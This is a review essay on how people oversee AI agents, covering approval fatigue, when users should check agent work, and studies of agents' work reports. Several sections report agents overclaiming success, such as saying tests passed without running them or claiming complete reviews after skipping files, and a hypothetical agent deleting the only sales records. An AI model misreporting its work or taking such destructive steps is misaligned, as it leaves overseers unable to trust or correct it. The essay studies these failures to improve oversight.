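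Several teachers at government schools refused AI marking even for quizzes with answer keys. They explained that students expected marking to show their teacher's effort. If the AI would have marked accurately, this refusal would be underreliance by the usual definitions. But if part of the value of marking is that a teacher has read the work, accurate marks from a machine don't provide all of that value. Eleven of the 13 teachers also kept AI out of encouraging students or supporting them emotionally. The researchers relied on what these few teachers said they did or would do, and didn't observe them working.

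Career advice has professional standards too, but they settle fewer questions. For their trial, Luettgau and colleagues had clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors write criteria for harmful advice, and trained a model to screen GPT-4o's messages. After reviewing the flagged messages, the researchers judged 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful. Such criteria could rule out telling the bookkeeper to resign with no savings and no job offer. But they would probably allow both "take the new job" and "stay where you are", so we can't use them to judge whether she was right to follow either one.

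In creative work, there may be no agreed standard even for what to rule out. A songwriter who keeps a chatbot's chorus may have rejected ten other versions and achieved what she wanted, and she may still like the song a year later. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which writers with AI help produced less varied ideas and more similar phrasing, even after they stopped using it. Each song could meet all four standards while songs became more alike. Researchers would have to compare many people's work to notice this, just as they would have to compare the career advice many people received to notice one chatbot telling thousands of restless bookkeepers to leave.

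## Whether complacency describes people who approve agent actions

If a chatbot tells the bookkeeper to resign, she still has to write to her employer herself. An agent with access to her email could send her resignation, so many agents ask for approval before they act. Someone who approves every request without much thought closely resembles the participants in the 1993 complacency experiment, who stopped watching an automated routine closely once it seemed to need no supervision.

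Suppose a programmer at a theatre asks a coding agent to fix a fault in the booking page. Over the next half hour, the agent asks to open files, run tests, install a package and delete a folder of old test data. The folder also holds the only copy of last month's sales records. She approves each request between messages to colleagues.

This is complacency only if she was monitoring the agent, monitored it less than an ideal observer in her position would have, and missed the failure as a result.

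### Whether approving is monitoring

In the 1993 experiment, participants had to look for malfunctions that the routine had missed without any sign. The programmer doesn't have to look for permission requests, because each one stops the agent until she approves or rejects what it proposes. Approving the deletion without opening the folder is a commission error, and automation bias seems a better name for it than complacency.

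She would be monitoring in the older sense if she also watched the agent work, ready to stop it. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found at least four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Many developers do watch the agent work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 69.2% said they step in while an agent is working, and 52.3% said they check the result once it has finished.

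Complacency can therefore describe a programmer who means to watch the agent but lets her attention drift. The term is harder to apply to one who switches off approval requests and leaves the room because she has decided that the task doesn't need monitoring. Whether that decision is wrong depends on how much monitoring the task needed.

### Competing work and rare failures

The 1993 participants became complacent only when they had other tasks to do, and people who use agents usually have other tasks. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. A developer in Salerno and colleagues' study complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

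Serious failures are also rare enough for people to stop expecting them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 355,942 actions from 5,851 real coding sessions. Only 0.3% matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as recursive deletions, and developers presumably wanted most of those.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people answer so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't establish fatigue, since someone who read every request carefully would also approve 97% if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do object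 to some of what it proposes, but a user can reject a sound plan because she prefers a different approach.

Better evidence comes from a coding study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

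We would expect complacency to produce this decline, but the decline explains only part of the result, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start. All the testers were working in a test environment, where a dangerous command threatened nothing of their own. Anthropic published the study to support a change to its product, in which an automatic classifier now reviews actions by default in place of many users. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

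Developers' own accounts are more mixed. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. An ideal observer would also be selective, so skimming a request to read a file isn't complacent if it leaves more attention for a deletion. People may overestimate how well they do this, though. Most testers approved the planted command, even though it was the kind of request that most developers say they examine.

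### Differences between a permission request and a gauge

Skitka's students knew which gauges to watch and what a reading in the red zone meant. The programmer has no fixed set of gauges. She would have to open the folder to judge the deletion and find out who publishes the package to judge that. People supervising agents that operate a screen may also have to choose where to look. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that a split-screen display forced participants to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions. Researchers therefore can't measure monitoring by counting how often someone looks at a known gauge.

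Requests also differ, so sixty harmless requests to read files are weak evidence that a request to delete a folder is safe, but they can still build a habit of clicking "approve".

The user who approves an agent's actions also benefits from its work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate. Monitoring is part of a pilot's job, but it delays the work a programmer is trying to finish.

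Her position also makes it harder to say what counts as a failure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the tasks they had given it. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action approved these seven 40% of the time. They approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but a public post about the trip only 21% of the time.

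Yan counts all of these approvals as failures to block overreach. But a user who is glad to have the flight confirmed has accepted an offer and hasn't missed anything. A user can make an unrequested action acceptable by wanting it, whereas a pilot's wishes don't change whether a gauge is in the red zone. Approving an unrequested action is a sign of complacency only if the user would have refused it had she understood it.

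Another group in Yan's study set standing rules for four kinds of action before the day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They answered about 11 requests each, compared with 18 for the group without rules, so having more requests to answer can't explain their higher approval rate. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because participants with rules saw only the kinds of request they had chosen to see. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test this.

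### How often an ideal observer would check

To say that someone monitored too little, we need a standard for how much is enough. Watching every step can't be the standard, because it would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. Checking only the final result can be inefficient too, because small error rates compound. If each step has an independent 3% chance of going wrong, a 20-step task has about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of finishing without an error.

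In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) propose a standard based on the user's time. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking a trip. The participants usually looked at the final result first. If it looked wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

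The model chooses the times for checks that minimise the expected total. If every step is equally reliable and takes equally long, the expected time from the last verified step, i, with the next check after step j, is

T(i, j) = c + pʲ⁻ⁱ V(j) + Σ pᵐ⁻ⁱ⁻¹(1 − p) × [(m − i)d + f + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

Here p is the chance that a step is right, and c is the time to confirm a result. The sum covers each step m, from i + 1 to j, where the first mistake could have happened. For each one, the user spends time d on every step she inspects and f on explaining the mistake, then waits r for every step the agent redoes. V is the shortest expected time to finish from a verified step, and is zero after the last step has passed its check. The program works backwards from the end of the task, finding the best next check for each step.

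The table applies a simplified version to a 20-step task. It uses Zhou and colleagues' timings for image editing: 10 seconds to confirm a result, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one. It treats redone steps as correct and leaves out the agent's first run and the time spent explaining mistakes.

| When the user checks | Expected time, 3% error rate per step | Expected time, 0.5% error rate per step |
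| --- | --- | --- |
| After every step | 214 seconds | 202 seconds |
| Every five steps | 68 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Halfway and at the end | 64 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Only at the end | 80 seconds | 24 seconds |

Checking halfway saves time when the error rate is 3%, but takes more time than it saves when the rate is 0.5%. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern for a 16-step task. In their model, it is best to check after nearly every step when steps are right 70% of the time or less, and only once, at the end, when they are right 99% of the time.

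They also tested the model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task once with checks at the times the model recommended and once with a check only at the end. Most participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, which cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

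Every run in this comparison contained a mistake, so the experiment overstates how much time the checks would save with an agent that usually makes none. Zhou and colleagues also set the checks for simulated agents that get each step right 87.5% to 93% of the time, which gives only about a one-in-three chance of a flawless run. Agents have become much more reliable since, so a user who would have checked too little with those agents may be checking enough now. But people also give better agents longer tasks. Even with a 0.5% error rate per step, a 200-step task has only a 37% chance of finishing without an error.

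The model is less useful as a standard for the programmer, because it counts only time. A check after step ten is no help if the agent deletes the sales records at step seven. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, which also follows from the general rule of weighing a check against the loss it could prevent. Their model also assumes that a user who checks will recognise a mistake, but participants in their preliminary study failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

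A better standard would combine the two by requiring a careful look before any irreversible action and periodic checks of the rest. Some products already work roughly this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. By this standard, the programmer was right to approve the requests to read files without a close look, but wrong to approve the deletion that way.

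### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Usage data show how people's oversight of agents changes with experience, but not whether it gets better or worse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns (the periods between the agent starting work and stopping) among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

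Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as a change in how experienced users supervise. They let the agent work without approving each action and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with a better sense of when they need to. If so, the rise isn't complacency, because these users have moved their attention to where it is more useful.

The same figures are compatible with complacency. A new user can refuse a request she dislikes, but someone who has switched off approval requests can only interrupt, so interruptions would rise even if she watched less closely. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks in which more goes wrong, as Anthropic acknowledges. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching mistakes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), while 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck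 or doing too much.

The figures also do not necessarily show that individuals changed their behavior. They cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

To tell the two interpretations apart, we would need to know how many serious mistakes the agent made and what share of them users stopped. The invented figures below are for 100 turns.

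| Users (invented figures) | Serious mistakes | Interruptions | Mistakes stopped | Share stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New | 10 | 5 | 3 | 30% |
| Experienced and monitoring better | 10 | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Experienced and complacent | 30 | 9 | 6 | 20% |

Interruptions rise from 5 to 9 in both cases. Researchers could fill in the other columns by having experts review a sample of sessions or by planting harmless faults. They would have to count the mistakes that users stopped by refusing a request and record how long each mistake went unnoticed. Following the same people over time would show whether individuals change. Randomly assigning some experienced users to approve every action again would show whether automatic approval makes them miss more mistakes.

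Other data from Anthropic are suggestive but inconclusive. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the staff's average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less because the agent fails less isn't complacency, but these averages don't show whether staff also missed a larger share of the remaining failures.

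How a product involves its users may matter as well as how attentive they are. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of involving them. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the choice of strategy affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them. If that also holds for coding agents, switching from approving actions to watching the agent could change how many bad actions a programmer faces without making her any better at stopping them.

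### Failures missed despite checking

Someone who monitors too little and misses a failure might have missed it even if she had monitored enough. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment provides the most direct evidence on this. Each of 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the mandatory tests didn't detect. The instructions warned participants that passing these tests did not guarantee correct code.

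Participants failed to fix the silent defect in 43 of the 71 tasks with usable results, and in 79% of those failures they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. What they did before handing the code over suggests that this was not complacency, although these figures alone would fit that description.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
| --- | --- |
| Made at least one check beyond the mandatory tests | 65 |
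| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Went on to fix it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its work wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero.

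Most of the failures therefore came after some checking, but participants often checked the wrong thing. After the first three tasks, they saw the results of their solutions. They made an extra check on 91% of tasks in the second round, compared with 92% in the first, but fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. Better-chosen checks seem to explain much of the improvement, although practice may also have helped.

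That doesn't rule out complacency, because one quick extra check was enough to count. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't, but part of the difference must be time spent fixing it. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Missing a defect doesn't necessarily show complacency, since a beginner could study the code for ten minutes and still not see the problem.

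One result does resemble the classic pattern. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task where the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A single success may have been enough to make them relax. But only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so it would take a larger experiment to confirm this.

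### Losing the skills that oversight needs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. Someone who delegates her programming gets less practice at looking for evidence, questioning an approach and working out why something fails. She also loses track of what the agent has done and why, so she is less able to step in when it goes wrong. Beginners may never acquire these skills.

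They wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns AI use in general, such as writing essays with a language model, or older kinds of automation. Dissanayake and colleagues found that better programmers caught more defects, which supports one part of the argument, but their results don't show that overseeing agents makes people worse programmers. People with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects, but the study compared them at only one time, so it can't show whether their skills had declined.

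If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the standard for how often to check has a flaw, because checking is worth less to someone who is unlikely to recognise a mistake. A programmer who has not read code for a year may be right to check very little now, if she only weighs effort against benefit. Her earlier lapses would then excuse the current one. A sounder standard would also count how each check affects her ability to do the next. Pilots practise flying by hand for a similar reason, even when the autopilot could do it.

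Mitchell and colleagues recommend training overseers to recognise fatigue, rotating them and giving them ways to preserve their skills. An employer could rotate staff whose job is to supervise agents. The theatre's programmer may have nobody to hand over to, but she could write some of the code herself, although the booking page would then take longer to fix.

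## Judging an agent by its plan and its own account of its work

Suppose the theatre's programmer had left the agent to work alone and come back to a message saying that it had fixed the booking page and removed some old test data, and that all the tests passed. The message doesn't mention that the agent also deleted last month's sales records, because the agent had not detected that they were in the same folder. The programmer remembers that the agent's plan looked sensible, so she accepts the work.

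She has judged the agent by two texts it wrote itself, whereas Skitka's students could check their aid against independent gauges. Older automation also reported on its own state, as the navigation system did on the *Royal Majesty*, but its designers had decided in advance what the display would show. A language model writes a new plan and a new report for each task, and any misunderstanding during the work may well reappear in the report.

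Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish three records of an agent's work: the plan it states, the log of its actions and the report it writes at the end. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the software that runs the agent records the log. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) use the term "substitution" for cases in which the system that acted also explains and validates what it did. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Records of what an agent had done were clearly visible in 37, but only four clearly described a check independent of the agent. Some systems may have such checks without describing them publicly.

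### Bias, complacency or misplaced trust in testimony

Accepting the agent's report is automation bias if the programmer used it in place of evidence she could reasonably have consulted, such as the log, and complacency if she read it when she should have been monitoring the agent. But she may also have believed the report as she would believe a colleague who said he had run the tests. Philosophers call this relying on testimony, and people could hardly work together without it. If so, her mistake was trusting an unreliable source.

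The remedy depends on which description fits. People who trust an agent's unreliable reports need to know how often those reports are wrong. If they already know this and still don't open the log, they need a quicker way to check the work or a stronger reason to do so.

The comparison with a colleague has limits. A colleague who wrongly says "done" three times loses people's trust and usually cares about losing it. An agent may start each session with no record of its earlier mistakes, so its user has to keep track of them, and she may not discover them all.

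By Jovchevski and colleagues' test, she shows automation bias only if the contradicting evidence was within reasonable reach. Such evidence often exists. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In 26 runs from one set of 58, a content filter stopped the agents and the surrounding software issued a final answer that no agent had written.

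Finding the evidence can take a long time, though. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a test in which five agents had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. It may be reasonable for a user to skip a log that long, and if the answer is wrong, misplaced trust seems a fairer description than bias. But searching a log for deletions takes seconds, so if the theatre's programmer skips even that, automation bias is the better term.

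### How accurate agents' reports are

Agents leave most of their actions out of their reports. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, since a complete report would be as long as the log. Unsupported claims are more worrying. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about how common such claims are, because they counted them with a language model whose results often differed from a human reader's.

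Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, provide a better estimate from the same collection of sessions. They compared 435 reports with the records of the work and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. That figure includes reports with claims that went beyond what the agent had established, even if those claims later turned out to be true.

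They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated success. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong copy of the project. Users needed about four more messages on average to sort out such a problem. Claims that users challenge may not be typical, since a false "done" is easier to notice than a wrong explanation of a fault.

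*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The researchers planted defects in sets of files and asked the agents to review them, for example to audit the security of a billing service. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else in the set. Even by this lenient rule, agents skipped at least one file in 68% of 1,140 reviews.

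| What the agent did | Reviews | Planted defects missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but their users at least knew to look further. Agents admitted this in only a fifth of incomplete reviews, so a report that mentioned no skipped files was weak evidence that the review was complete. If agents never reported skipping files when they had opened them all, the chance that a review was incomplete fell only from 68% before the user read the report to about 63% after she read one that mentioned no skipped files.

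Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because agents didn't reliably overclaim on simpler sets of files, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The evidence is more favourable in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), where two coding agents ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps with a readable record of their actions. The study still confirmed 13 over-claims, including two in which the agent said it had finished although its code passed none of the hidden tests.

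Errors in agents' reports seem to make the work look more successful than it was, whereas a faulty gauge can read too high or too low. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may favour reports that look successful over those in which the agent admits a gap, though they did not test this. If they are right, the reports will be least informative when the work has gone wrong.

Comparing the report with the log can expose many of these errors. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, that checks each claim in a report against the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, while the same model found 60% when simply asked to look for them. The detector is closer to an independent gauge than anything in the report itself, but a programmer who relied on it could still make omission errors when it flagged nothing.

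### Four shortcuts for reviewing an agent's work

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed talked more about reviewing an agent's finished work than about any other kind of oversight. Some said they read every line of its code, but the researchers also found shortcuts. Several developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent had done. One looked at the plan and the result but said, "I don't care what it does in between". Developers often took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as "a complete black box".

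Developers also skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries of changes for anything that looked wrong. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar to them. One developer, who had been new to the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident if the agents agreed.

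Dhanorkar and Passi call these shortcuts "necessary adaptations". They argue that agents will always be too fast and complex for people to check completely, so developers have to settle for a review that is good enough. At first, one researcher saw the shortcuts as risky and the other saw them as ways of coping. They resolved the disagreement by looking at why developers used the shortcuts.

But a developer's reasons for using a shortcut don't show that it works, and the study didn't measure how many mistakes each one let through. The need for some shortcut also doesn't show that people need these four. For example, the theatre's programmer could buy a test ticket on the booking page in about the time it takes to read a summary, and would see the result without relying on the agent's description. The argument is also limited by the sample, since twelve of the developers worked for the same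 company as the researchers, and most delegated small tasks, which are easier to review.

Relying on tests is the easiest of the four shortcuts to defend, because running code produces evidence that the agent doesn't write itself. Much of that advantage disappears if the agent also wrote the tests. Code that passes can also still be defective, as it was in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

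Dhanorkar and Passi see signs of automation bias in the habit of trusting agents in unfamiliar areas. That habit can be reasonable by Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, since an agent may well be more reliable with a programming library than a developer who has never used it, and the developer can't learn much from checking the code. But a developer who can't judge the code also can't tell when the agent is wrong, and may need to ask a person who knows the library. Asking a second agent is a weaker check, because models trained on similar material can make the same mistake.

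Treating the plan as a guide to the work is harder to defend. In the sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare the plan with the work, agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. Departing from the plan is often sensible, and it did not predict whether a developer later had to change the agent's code. But a developer who has read only the plan doesn't know what the agent did.

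An agent's final report may not show that the agent departed from its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log of its actions. Part of this pattern follows from how they measured resemblance. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. The finding is still a reason not to treat a report that agrees with the plan as confirmation that the agent followed the plan.

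### Plausible plans

People can also struggle to tell a flawed plan from a sound one. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people to work on six everyday tasks with a simulated assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model by current standards. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct individual actions, do both or do neither. The table shows the results for the 63 participants who could do neither.

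| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Result was correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currencies | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, these participants trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones (86% and 87%). The flaw could be hard to see. For example, the currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. A tutorial had explained this limit, but the plan still read like a sensible description of the task.

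The results also show that judging the plans perfectly would not have been enough to predict whether the assistant would get a task right. It usually got the credit card task right despite a flawed plan, and it usually chose an itinerary for the Japan trip that didn't match the request, even though the plan was sound.

He and colleagues expected people who could edit plans to become more critical of them, but editing did not bring trust closer to the quality of the plans. It slightly improved the currency plan and made the sound plans slightly worse. Letting people correct individual actions raised the share of correct results on the trip task from 6% to 23% but made no clear difference to accuracy on the other tasks. Current agents would fail these tasks far less often, but people may not have become better at recognising a flawed plan by reading it.

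### Clearer displays of the agent's trace

A better display might make an agent's account easier to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) explored this in three studies of 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates websites.

In the first study, participants supervised the agent with its ordinary trace. One ordered a pizza with side dishes, read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart, and believed it, although the cart contained only two. Another task was to compare an aquarium's prices for annual passes and daily tickets. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

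The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text with citations, and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so these figures are only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This resembles being convinced by a chatbot's fluent reasons, except that these reasons concern what the agent did. An agent can take reasonable steps in a search and still fail because it misread one page.

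In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the trace and compared this display with the trace alone. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. The last column gives Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Trace alone | New display | Hedges' g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
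| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly only because people accepted more of the correct answers, two of which they had rejected when they saw only the trace. The new display may therefore have helped people find errors faster, but it did not help them find more.

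With so few participants, even the gain in speed is uncertain, because the range of plausible values includes no effect. The range for the rise in confidence only just excludes no effect, and that result rests on 11 missed errors under each display. The rise is still worrying, because a user who feels sure of a wrong answer is less likely to look further.

The design of the display is one possible cause. The researchers put a green tick beside each requirement that had been met according to the agent's own trace, even where the trace was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that these ticks may have raised people's confidence. The ticks repeated the agent's account in a more convincing form, because a tick looks like the result of an independent check.

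### A correct number from the wrong method

Outside software, an agent's result can pass a check even though the work behind it was unsound. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory whose researchers test agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to use video tracking data to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures.

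That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the range the researchers had set as correct. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. The lead researcher described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

A scientist who accepted that number would not have overrelied on the agent under the usual definition, because the output was not wrong. But she would have had no good reason to believe it, and the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with another group of flies. Judging whether a research output is correct therefore has to include judging the method. Passi and Singh argue that asking an agent to explain its actions is a poor substitute for records that people can audit. Their account comes from one laboratory that was looking for failures, so it can't show how often such failures happen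 in everyday research.

Another task gives an example of more independent evidence. The agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Before looking at any labels, the lead researcher checked a plot of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, something has already gone wrong, however convincing the agent's account is.

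The plot would not reveal every error. Some programming languages number the first frame of a video zero and others number it one. If the agent mixes the two conventions, every label can shift by one frame while the plot still looks right. Someone would have to compare a few labels with the video to catch that.

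## New definitions of overreliance for language models

Under the usual definition of overreliance, the scientist who accepted the fruit fly result did not overrely on AI, but under several newer definitions she may have. Some of these depend on what happened afterwards or on how well she would have done without AI, while others depend on how much thought she gave the output.

### Accepting a wrong output

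In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a 2024 synthesis of about 50 papers for Microsoft, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu add a cause to the usual definition of overreliance. They say it happens when users accept incorrect outputs because they underestimate their own performance or overestimate the system's. Taken literally, this excludes people who accept incorrect outputs for other reasons. Students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid's reliability but still followed its wrong directives, so by this definition they didn't overrely unless they also underestimated their own performance.

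Passi and colleagues point out that most studies assume somebody knows the right answer and an output is either wholly right or wholly wrong. Generative AI often breaks both assumptions, so they prefer Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, under which relying on the AI is appropriate if people should expect it to do better than they would. This standard deals well with luck, but it doesn't solve the problem of partly right outputs, because someone still has to weigh a draft's true claims against its false ones. Passi and colleagues nonetheless present it as a response to that problem.

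Researchers still use the usual definition of overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) illustrates it with a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. The definition doesn't require this failure to check, so a doctor who compared the diagnosis with the symptoms and still wrongly accepted it would also have overrelied.

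### Missing the desired outcome

For open-ended tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues propose to judge reliance by its results:

- Appropriate reliance is relying on the model and achieving the desired outcome.
- Overreliance is relying on the model and not achieving it.
- Underreliance is not relying on the model and not achieving it, when only relying on the model would have worked.

Researchers would measure the outcome immediately for a factual task, but days or weeks later for advice or planning.

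These definitions are lopsided because only underreliance requires that the person's choice changed the outcome. A man who uses a chatbot to appeal a parking fine and loses counts as overrelying, even if no appeal could have succeeded. Adding the same condition to overreliance would fix this, but it would also make the proposal a counterfactual definition, which compares what happened with what would have happened without AI.

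Elsewhere in the same paper, Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance differently, as relying on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. To count real incidents, they had three language models apply this definition to 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database. The definition works for a database of things that went wrong. In ordinary use, it would also cover people who skipped a necessary check and still got what they wanted, which counts as appropriate reliance under the outcome definition.

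### Doing worse than one would alone

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines users as over-reliant when they try to follow AI advice on a problem that they "would solve more effectively on their own". Hunter and colleagues wanted a definition that employers could test.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) had used a similar but narrower idea, in which the suggestion is wrong and the person would have chosen better alone. Hunter and colleagues don't require the advice to be wrong. A gifted speechwriter who accepts a dull but accurate draft overrelies by their definition but not by the narrower one. They also count the attempt, so she overrelies even if an editor rejects the draft before anyone hears it.

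A reliance drill secretly adds mistakes to an AI system's output to see whether users reject them, much as employers send staff fake scam emails. In one hypothetical example, doctors review AI-drafted emails to patients, and about one draft in 1,000 contains a planted medical error. If a doctor tries to send a faulty draft, the software blocks it and the organisation flags the doctor as "potentially" over-reliant.

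That caution is necessary because the drill doesn't show what the doctor would have written alone. Hunter and colleagues assume that doctors' own emails are accurate enough that any AI draft with a harmful error would be worse than what the doctor would have written. This is reasonable for doctors in general, but a doctor who already believed the draft's false claim would have made the same mistake unaided.

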